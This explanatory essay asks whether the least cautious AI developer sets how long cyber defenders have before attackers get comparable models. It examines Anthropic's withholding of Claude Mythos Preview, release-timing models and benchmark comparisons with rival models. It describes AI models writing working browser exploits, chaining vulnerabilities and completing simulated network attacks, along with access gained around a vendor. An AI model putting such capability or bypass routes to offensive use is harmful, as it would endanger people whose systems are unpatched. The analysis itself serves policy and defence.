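# Does the least cautious AI developer decide how long cyber defenders have to prepare?

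## What is a defensive head start, and who is said to set its length?

A defensive head start is the time between when defenders first get access to a new capability and when attackers can first use a comparable one. The idea has become prominent with artificial intelligence (AI) models that can search software for security flaws and write attacks that exploit them. A developer that has trained such a model can withhold it from the general public and give access to the people who maintain important software, so that they can repair what they can before attackers have a similar tool. But the developer does not control its rivals, and once another company, at home or abroad, releases a model of about the same strength, attackers can use that one. Critics conclude that the least cautious developer decides how long defenders have, which leads easily to the claim that any single company's caution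 matters little.

### From flaw to repair

Large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider crash a machine, read private data or take control. Security engineers call such a mistake a vulnerability. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control. Writing one is a separate job from finding the vulnerability, and often takes more skill. A vulnerability is a zero-day while the software's maintainers do not know about it. Once they have disclosed and repaired it, it becomes an N-day, which attackers can still use against any machine whose owner has not installed the repair.

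Well-meaning people who find a software flaw follow a practice called responsible disclosure, which CEPA's *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking?* summarises as notifying the vendor, allowing time for a repair, and then publishing. If the flaw is in the part of the Firefox browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, writes the repair and adds it to its public source code. Users remain vulnerable until they receive the repair in the next release and restart the browser. The time between a repair becoming visible in public code and reaching users' machines is called the patch gap. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 Firefox repairs and found a median gap of 19 days before the release, which is fast for the industry.

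The gap is dangerous because an attacker can compare the code before and after the correction and work back from the changed lines to the flaw. For years this was slow, specialised work. WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft had issued the relevant repair. Xiao and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, gave the 18 Firefox corrections to the company's model Claude Mythos Preview and asked it for exploits. It produced eight that worked, the first in just under an hour. For that flaw, the repaired browser came out 18 days after the correction had become public. The step that used to hold up most attackers had shrunk to hours, although the test was easier than a real attack. The model only had to exploit the JavaScript engine, outside the full browser, and didn't have to find targets, deliver the exploit or escape detection.

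Defenders can use the same abilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple set-up in which the model receives a program and a short request to find a vulnerability, reads the code, runs the program to test its guesses, and writes a report. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. Models can also sort incoming reports, remove duplicates and draft repairs.

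After the discovery, defenders have more steps to complete than attackers. An attacker needs a working exploit and a machine that is still vulnerable. On the defending side, someone must confirm the report, a maintainer must write and test a fix, a vendor must ship it, and thousands or millions of owners must install it. Anthropic hired security professionals to check reports by hand before sending them on, partly to avoid overwhelming volunteer maintainers with unconfirmed ones. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

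### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic said it limited access because the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and because such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". The company was most worried about the model's ability to build exploits, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, whereas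 Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, estimated that other companies would have similar models in six to 18 months (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*). By 2 June Anthropic was forecasting six to 12 months, and it warned that those companies might release their models without safeguards against misuse (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

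### What the developer still controls

Anthropic's choice was one of several ways to handle a finished model, and they differ mainly in what the developer can still do afterwards.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Not the general public; at most, people the developer picks | Decide on every user, as long as nobody steals the model |
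| Vetted access | Users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Monitor use, change the terms, end access |
| Guarded release | Any customer, through the developer's own servers | Filter requests, watch for misuse, bar users, withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who can download the model and has the computers to run it | Nothing about the copies already out |

Developers often combine withholding with vetted access, as in Project Glasswing, where only selected defenders got the model. Vetted access can also become quite broad. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a three-tier programme through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer of the usual blocks on cyber work.

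Developers have less control over access to their models in practice than on paper. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, reports that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. Guarded release depends on filters that stop attackers without stopping security staff who ask nearly the same questions. In June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built filters good enough for a model this strong.

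A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model without the developer. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical comparison of release policies, assumes that a skilled attacker will remove any safeguards that come with open weights, though the safeguards may still deter casual misuse. Running a model is also harder than downloading it. In the Interconnects essay *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guesses that a model of Mythos's size would need on the order of a hundred high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day. He warns against relying on the exact figure, but a cost anywhere near it would exclude many small-time attackers and be a minor expense for a government.

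### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim about the least cautious developer has a weak form and a strong form, which are easy to confuse. The weak form is only that the head start ends when any developer first releases a comparable model. If three companies hold a model back and a fourth publishes one that does the same job, attackers will use the fourth company's model, so the other three cannot extend the head start by waiting longer.

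There is a good economic reason to expect that date to come. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, observes that the cost of training the very best model keeps rising while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls fast. The ability to break into a power grid is one such fixed level, so restricting it becomes harder every year as more developers can afford to reach it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had likewise argued that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Schneier (2026), in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, saw no reason to believe Mythos was unique and noted that OpenAI had already announced a restricted cyber model of its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds, in *After Mythos*, that Anthropic's restraint was voluntary and that little would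 reliably compel the next developer to copy it.

The strong form of the claim is that one developer's restraint therefore matters little. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* comes close to this, arguing that restricting access may become increasingly ineffective as open-weight and rival models catch up, and that the effort should go into equipping defenders. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* says that cheap open models already match Mythos at identifying certain flaws. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* accepts that restriction provides "friction and time" but denies that friction amounts to safety. Aspen Digital and Transformer were both arguing against restrictions by the US government, which in June had temporarily barred exports of two later Anthropic models, but their reasoning applies equally to a company that restricts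 itself.

Others accept the weak claim but reject the strong one. Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and thinks modest delays are worth having if society uses them to prepare. Lambert, who defends open models, calls their six-to-18-month lag behind closed ones a "total blessing". According to the article in Just Security, restriction will probably slow the spread of Mythos-level abilities without preventing it, but Project Glasswing is still a chance for defence. In May 2025, writers in Lawfare had proposed giving a small coalition of key defenders early access to the strongest models, a very similar plan meant to give them a head start on attackers.

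The strong claim does not follow from the weak one, because a rival's release fixes only the end of the head start. The leading developer chooses when it begins by deciding when defenders get access. Had Anthropic put Mythos Preview on open sale on 7 April without effective filters, most defenders would have started on the same day as the attackers. Holding it back created a head start, which a rival six months behind would limit to six months but not eliminate. The comparison is slightly artificial, since Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned a general release of this version. The strong claim needs a further premise, either that rivals follow so closely that the head start hardly exists or that defenders cannot do much with it. Both are questions of fact, and the answers may differ from one model to the next.

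Withholding a model may also delay the rival release that ends the head start. Developers can train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and Just Security attributes the quick progress of Chinese companies partly to it. Withholding a model leaves rivals fewer outputs to copy, though it is hard to say how much this delays them.

A "comparable" model is one good enough to replace the withheld model for a stated task, so the head start can be over for one task and continue for another. R Street's evidence comes from Aisle, a security company, which ran eight inexpensive models on the relevant code and reported that all eight detected a flaw Mythos had made famous. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than searching an entire program for it or, harder still, building the exploit. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities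 Overstated?* (undated) finds that Aisle's results do not hold up when models face similar conditions, and that Mythos was well ahead on tests of discovery and exploitation, though not on most other cyber skills.

Commey offers a better argument for the strong claim. Withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to the capability. A state agency may steal the model, distil it or buy access through a middleman, while a small company's security team goes without. If well-equipped attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restriction can delay the defenders more than those attackers. Commey still does not conclude that release is preferable, since it would also give the capability to the many opportunists who could not have found a substitute.

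### Calendar time and usable time

Six months on the calendar can be worth a great deal to one defender and nothing to another. The usable head start is the part of the time in which repairs are actually installed on the systems at risk. Commey puts the requirement for a period of early access followed by public release as a simple inequality:

$$T_P < \min\{T_S, \tau\}$$

Here $T_P$ is when the selected defenders finish putting their protection in place, $T_S$ is when capable attackers obtain a substitute, and $\tau$ is the date of the developer's own public release. If someone finds a flaw in the first week but the repair isn't in place until after attackers have a substitute, $T_P$ is later than $T_S$ and the condition fails. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), another mathematical treatment of early access, leaves competition between developers to future work, so it is of little help with the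 case where a rival sets the deadline.

Installing a patch takes time even when the process is automatic. Xiao and colleagues point out that Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically needs seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11. Industrial control systems and medical devices often have to wait for a fixed maintenance window, or for the vendor if no one else can change the software. By June, Anthropic itself said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

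How long the benefit lasts is also uncertain. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security expert Alex Stamos describes an optimistic scenario in which defenders can find and fix a "huge but finite pool of flaws". In his pessimistic scenario, each new model exposes kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined, and repairs made during one head start would help little in the next.

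Early access also reaches some defenders long before others. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier thinks it sensible to start with the largest vendors, who can patch widely used software before adversaries catch up, but he says this leaves out industrial, medical and custom-built financial software. A former employee of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is harsher in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, arguing that Project Glasswing "protects the protected" and widens the gap for operators without strong security teams. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. These organisations' head start began eight weeks after the public announcement, and a rival's release would end it on the same day as everyone else's.

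## How much does one developer's restraint add to the head start?

A small model shows how the separate decisions of several developers combine into one deadline. Suppose developer $i$ first has the dangerous capability at time $a_i$ and holds it back for a period $h_i$, so that it releases at $a_i + h_i$. Attackers need only one comparable model, so the head start ends at the earliest of these release dates. If the leading developer gives defenders access at time zero, the length of the head start is

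$$H = \min_i\,(a_i + h_i)$$

This is an illustration, not a finding about real companies. It assumes that developers keep to their release dates, attackers can use any release, and nobody steals a model before it is released.

### An example with three developers

Developer A reaches the capability at month 0 and plans to hold it back for a year. Developer B reaches it at month 2 and holds it back for six months. Developer C reaches it at month 5 and releases it two weeks later.

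| Developer | Reaches the capability | Holds it back for | Releases | Head start if this developer alone had released at once | Months its restraint adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | 12 months | Month 12 | 0 months | 5.5 |
| B | Month 2 | 6 months | Month 8 | 2 months | 3.5 |
| C | Month 5 | 0.5 months | Month 5.5 | 5 months | 0.5 |

The head start lasts 5.5 months, until C releases. All of it depends on A's restraint, because defenders would have had no head start if A had released immediately. But A cannot extend it past C's release. Holding for 18 months instead of 12 adds nothing, and releasing at month 5.5 would have given defenders the same amount of time.

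Only C can extend the head start by waiting longer, and only until B releases at month 8. If C holds its model for six more months, defenders gain just 2.5 months. Defenders would get the full year that A was willing to wait only if someone persuaded both B and C to wait that long too.

The months in the last column add up to 9.5, more than the head start itself. They overlap because several developers had the model from month 2 onwards, and any of them could have ended the head start, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the 5.5 months belongs to A. A's restraint mattered here, even though more of it would not help. People who argue that one company's caution matters little often confuse these two points, and conclude that the company's existing caution doesn't matter because more of it wouldn't help.

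If A had given defenders access only at month 1, they would have had 4.5 months to prepare. Giving them access a month earlier adds as much time as persuading C to wait another month, and A can do it alone.

*The Oracle's Gambit* estimates how long a developer in A's position should wait if no rival interferes. It uses a game with weekly rounds in which a defender tries to find, patch and test flaws while an attacker tries to find and exploit them. The chance that a step succeeds depends on which AI model the player has. Giving both players a better model at the same time hardly helps the defender, who has more steps to complete. For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best choice was to give the defender exclusive access to the model for 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release.

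Those figures are uncertain because a panel of five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, supplied the success rates, and the researchers chose the penalty for delay themselves. With one flaw instead of two, the best window falls to 12 weeks. In either case, a rival's release in week 10 would end the window that week.

### The least cautious developer and the earliest releaser

The least cautious developer, the one with the shortest hold $h_i$, isn't necessarily the first to release, because release order depends on $a_i + h_i$. The two are easy to confuse in the example because C is both.

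A careless developer shortens the head start only if it reaches the capability early enough to release before the others. Suppose C is as careless as before but reaches the capability at month 9 instead, after B has released at month 8. B then sets the length of the head start, even though it holds its model twelve times as long as C does, and C's haste doesn't shorten it. If B reaches the capability only at month 7 and C at month 14, A releases first, at month 12, so the most cautious of the three sets the length of the head start.

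A gap of five months is realistic. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The comparison uses AISI's own tests, so it does not by itself show when a particular attack becomes possible.

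Real developers do not know their rivals' dates, and this changes the advice to A. Commey treats every route to a substitute, including a competitor's release, theft and distillation, as having a constant chance of opening at any moment. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. Two rivals that would each take 12 months on average will produce a first release after six months on average, since either may come early. Write $\lambda$ for the combined monthly rate, here one sixth. If A holds its model for $h$ months, the expected head start is

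$$E[H] = \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda h}}{\lambda}$$

That gives an average head start of about 5.2 months if A holds back for 12 months, and about 5.7 if it holds back for 18. The extra six months added nothing when C's release date was certain, but now they add half a month on average, because there is some chance that no rival will have released in the first 12. Under uncertainty, longer restraint keeps adding to the head start, but by sharply smaller amounts.

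### The unilateralist's curse

So far the length of each hold has been taken as given. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why the earliest release would tend to come too early even if developers were responsible and most of them judged the danger correctly. When any member of a group can take a step alone, the member with the most favourable view of it decides for everyone. The larger the group, the more likely it is that one member is badly mistaken.

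If releasing a model would do net harm and each of $N$ developers independently misjudges it as safe with probability $p$, the chance that at least one releases is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If five developers each have a 20% chance of error, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes the harmful release is 67%. With ten developers, it is 89%.

The same effect shortens the head start when developers disagree only about timing. Suppose five developers reach the capability in the same month and defenders need a year to prepare. Each developer estimates how long defenders need and holds its model back for that long. The errors in these estimates are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three months. The average delay is then 12 months, but the shortest of the five will on average be about 8.5 months, even though no developer is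 reckless or biased.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case that resembles withholding a model. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than disclosure would.

They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One way is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. Another is for each person to lower their own estimate of the benefit, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below their estimate because the winner is usually whoever overestimated most. In the paper's example, where the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, a member of a group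 of four should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 1, rather than more than zero.

If neither works, the members can keep their opinions but let the group decide, by following existing laws or customs, by voting, or by asking themselves how a vote would go. Voting works well when errors are independent. If each of the five developers has a 20% error rate, a majority would wrongly favour release only about 6% of the time.

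Several problems with the vote also apply to AI. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, one of which wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding that nation, because doing so might encourage others to comply, but excluding a developer does not stop it from releasing. A vote among those who have the capability also leaves out anyone who decided not to build it because it seemed too dangerous, and everyone whose computers are at risk. National law can settle the matter within a country, but the country with the most favourable view of release can still act unilaterally by allowing it.

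*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also raises a theoretical objection. It accepts the formula but points out that the formula describes agents who act on their own impression without asking what the others' restraint means. A developer's choice to release or hold back makes a difference only if nobody else releases. If the others are acting on their own impressions, they must all have judged release harmful. Suppose five developers have impressions that are right 80% of the time, and release was as likely to be good as bad to begin with. By the post's formula, a developer that favours release and knows the other four do not should put the chance that release is good at about 1.5%.

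Even careful developers would sometimes act on a favourable impression. If they all held back whatever their impressions, their silence would carry no information, and each would again have reason to trust its own impression. The stable outcome is for each to act on a favourable impression only some of the time. In the post's example of 15 agents who are each right 75% of the time, an agent with a favourable impression acts about 15% of the time. By the same formulas, at least one agent would wrongly go ahead in about 43% of harmful cases. That figure would be 99% if the agents simply followed their own impressions, and under 2% if they shared their impressions and followed the majority.

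AI developers can also watch each other. When a company publicly withholds a model, a rival that later builds a similar one learns that the company thought its model dangerous. It is less clear how much the rival should infer from this, because controlled access also protects a developer's revenue and its hold over customers, as Commey notes. The rival may therefore mistake caution for a commercial decision.

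Another criticism is that acting alone has often done good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, also on LessWrong, cites Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman and warns that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and concede that the historical record may favour mavericks. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) adds that people may already conform by instinct about as much as they should, in which case a deliberate rule would overcorrect. These are good reasons not to apply the principle everywhere, but they are weaker for a model that builds exploits. The LessWrong essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, and commercial pressure pushes a developer towards release, so there is no obvious excess of restraint to correct.

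Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, distinguishes the cases more usefully, by whether institutions already catch individual mistakes, as many do. A chemist who finds a promising but possibly harmful molecule should usually pass it on, because years of drug testing will follow. The curse matters most where no such filter exists. Armstrong lists rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. Cyber defence has institutions for handling a single flaw, such as responsible disclosure, but in April 2026 it had nothing as settled for releasing a model that finds thousands of flaws.

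The theory differs most from the AI industry in assuming that everyone wants what is best for all and that they disagree only in their estimates. A commenter on the LessWrong essay notes that the argument no longer follows when people have different values or incentives. A company that releases a model to win customers may already agree with its rivals about the danger, so sharing evidence will not change its decision, and it has no reason to respect a vote. The earliest-release formula still applies, because a developer's motive for releasing a model makes no difference to an attacker. Removing bad motives would not be enough, because under the unilateralist's curse a well-meaning developer could still release too early by underestimating the danger.

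### When the assumptions fail

The 67% figure assumes that the five developers make independent errors. If they all relied on the same evidence and the same advisers, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release would be 20%, the same as for a single developer. If they shared one judgement half the time and decided separately the other half, the chance would be about 44%. The figure for real companies is probably between 20% and 67%, but a handful of releases is too few to estimate it.

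Governments can create a common influence on purpose. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release. If screening held C's model back for a month instead of two weeks, the head start in the example would grow from 5.5 months to six. If the order didn't cover C, it could delay A and B without lengthening the head start.

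Developers also respond to what they expect of each other, which can work against defenders. Suppose B learns that C will release at month 5.5. Waiting from then until month 8 would protect nobody and may lose B customers, so B is tempted to release just before C. B would then release first and shorten the head start, even though C hasn't released yet.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies a similar temptation in a mathematical model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). In the model, each competitor would suffer the harm from a catastrophe whether it led or followed, so that harm doesn't affect its choice between the two. But a competitor that believes its safeguards are better than its rival's has more reason to race the more it fears a catastrophe.

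The result concerns a winner-takes-all contest and may not carry over to cyber models, but it shows why caution and arrival dates may be linked. If A, a cautious developer, reaches the capability a month earlier and its rivals keep to their schedules, defenders' head start grows by a month. If the race makes B and C a month faster too, the head start stays the same length but begins and ends a month sooner.

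Withholding a model may cause rivals to catch up sooner. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an opinion piece, argues that restrictions by the US government and Anthropic have led businesses and countries to speed up their efforts to obtain AI that nobody can cut off. Those efforts could cancel some or all of the delay from giving rivals fewer outputs to distil.

For a single model, though, provoking rivals can reduce the time that A's restraint gains for defenders, but it cannot leave them with less time than an immediate release would, as long as A is still first. If A's restraint provoked C into arriving at month 3 instead of month 5, the head start would fall to 3.5 months, compared with zero if A had released immediately. The damage could come with the next model, when a rival that has built up its own research and computing power starts closer behind A.

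The formula's least realistic assumption is that the capability is a single threshold that a developer has or hasn't crossed. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort breaks security work into separate tasks, including searching a large program, recognising a flaw, checking whether a report is correct, writing a repair and building an exploit. Fort works for Aisle, which has a commercial interest in showing that the surrounding system matters more than the model. Even so, Aisle's tests of small models show that a model's rank can change greatly from task to task. Models that recognised a flaw in a short piece of code often still reported it after the code had been repaired.

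Aisle had given those models the relevant code and, as *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* notes, hints about the kind of mistake to look for. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that chained together four vulnerabilities. A model can be good enough at finding mistakes with hints and the relevant code years, or perhaps only months, before it can write an exploit like that.

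Each task therefore needs its own arrival dates and its own minimum. If C's model can recognise flaws but not build exploits, its release at month 5.5 ends the head start for the first task, while the head start for the second runs until B's release at month 8. An attacker may still not be ready when a model is released. Interconnects points out that a model needs a harness, the software that lets it use tools, as well as weights and computing power. An attacker who has to assemble these separately can start only when the last of them is in place. If C published its weights at month 5.5 but a small criminal group could not get the chips to run them until month 9, the group could start sooner with B's hosted model at month 8, provided B's filters failed to stop them.

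## How soon did comparable models follow Claude Mythos Preview?

For building exploits, the first comparable model that anyone could download was GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). It was released a little under five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Rivals that kept their weights private were quicker. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the announcement and GPT-5.6 about three months after it. GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on a leading test of exploit-building.

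| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it | – |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 16 days |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 | 10 weeks |
| July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | About 3 months |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives selected security partners access | 4.2 months |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 4.7 months |

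The last date is approximate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said on 14 August that it would hold the weights back for two weeks of safety work. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* places the launch in August. If the delay lasted the full two weeks, the weights came out between 28 and 31 August.

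Anthropic had expected comparable models to take longer. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues gave the company's forecast of six to 12 months, which meant late November at the earliest. Logan Graham's estimate in April had pointed to October. GLM-5.3's weights came out about 14 weeks after the May forecast, and on 29 September Anthropic wrote that comparable models "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Whether the forecast was wrong depends on how close GLM-5.3 comes to Mythos Preview.

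### OpenAI's models

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in security flaws. On one range, The Last Ones, a model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

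Ten attempts per model are too few to show with much confidence that one is better. More than a third of the time, two equally good models with nine successes between them would have scores at least this far apart. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI's shorter tasks don't distinguish the two models either, because both solved nearly all of the longest ones.

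*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) separates the models better. It treats exploitation as a series of steps. Lee and Brumley argue that earlier tests counted a crash as success and so missed the hard part. Their test uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. Software then checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses inside the engine.

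On this test, Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the available capabilities and GPT-5.5 captured 40.7%, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The gap was wider at the highest level, full code execution. In May, Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview had achieved this on 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model had achieved it on any in the standard set-up. Yet on CAISI's collection of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 was therefore comparable to Mythos Preview on those puzzles, and perhaps at attacking a simulated network, but not at building browser exploits.

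OpenAI closed that gap by July, when SC Media reported that GPT-5.6 had passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. It may have done so earlier with a specialised model. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber had outperformed Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on unnamed "key benchmarks". OpenAI put filters on its public models and limited GPT-5.6's strongest cyber functions to vetted users, so attackers may not have had access to these capabilities as soon as OpenAI did.

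### Open-weight models before August

AISI's July study found open-weight models four to seven months behind, based on two tests. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw, taking a compiled program apart or breaking weak encryption. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. In the second, AISI ran each model ten times on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps on average, about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

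AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going. Only eight of the 70 narrow tasks call for an expert with ten or more years' experience, so the set is a poor guide to the rare skill that worried Anthropic most. AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

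CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 produced nearly the same result as AISI's narrow tasks. CAISI judged the model's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February. But Opus 4.6 had almost never turned a Firefox flaw into a working exploit. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the capabilities on ExploitBench, well under half of Mythos Preview's score.

The results were different for finding flaws. The security company Semgrep tested models on one common kind, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see the record they requested. SC Media reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, compared with 37% for the best Claude model. Semgrep cautioned that this was one run on one dataset. Semgrep's own search software made more difference than the choice of model, since GPT-5.5 scored 61% with it. Drew Dennison, Semgrep's technology chief,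 told SC Media that Mythos stood out for producing working exploits and that "nothing open-weight is close to that".

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came somewhat closer in July. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results. The model captured 32.2% of the capabilities on ExploitBench, against 76.2% for the leading US models. It did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models did so on 20. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts.

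That single success may matter more than the average. If the true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who could retry unnoticed would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This reasoning applies mainly to badly defended networks, because the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access.

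### How close did GLM-5.3 come?

Z.ai's own figures already suggested that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview and well behind its successor, Mythos 5. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. But it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 tasks against 247 on a six-hour test of building attacks. CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2% on ExploitBench, only a little above GLM-5.3's score. Those two scores come from different set-ups, so the small difference between them means little. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21.4% in one government test and 24.4% in another.

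Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on the same 41 browser flaws. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 percentage points, so GLM-5.3 could be anywhere from three points better than Mythos Preview to six points worse. But the attempts are not independent, because each model made an average of ten per flaw, and a model that can exploit a flaw once will tend to do it again. Results on 41 flaws in a single browser engine may also differ from results on other software.

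The comparison still puts GLM-5.3 in a different class from GLM-5.2, which produced no complete exploits on these flaws in the joint government tests. Anthropic's second comparison provides much weaker evidence. On 100 randomly selected tasks from a private test of taking control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on four and Mythos Preview on six. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none, and *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports the same for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another Chinese model. Four successes in 100 are compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 10%. The difference between four successes and none could also be due to chance, because if two equally good models had four successes between them, there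 would be about a 6% chance that all four belonged to GLM-5.3.

Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the model. Kumari reports that in one session it found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them so that a malicious web page could read files from a visitor's computer. This is closer to a real attack than a benchmark is, but the model's contribution is harder to judge because specialists took part.

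Anthropic is an interested party, because evidence that a freely available Chinese model is dangerous supports its policy of restricted access and makes a cheaper competitor look reckless. On the other hand, announcing that a free download nearly equals its restricted model does not help Anthropic's sales. Outsiders can repeat the ExploitBench comparison, because the test is public, but not the one with 100 private tasks.

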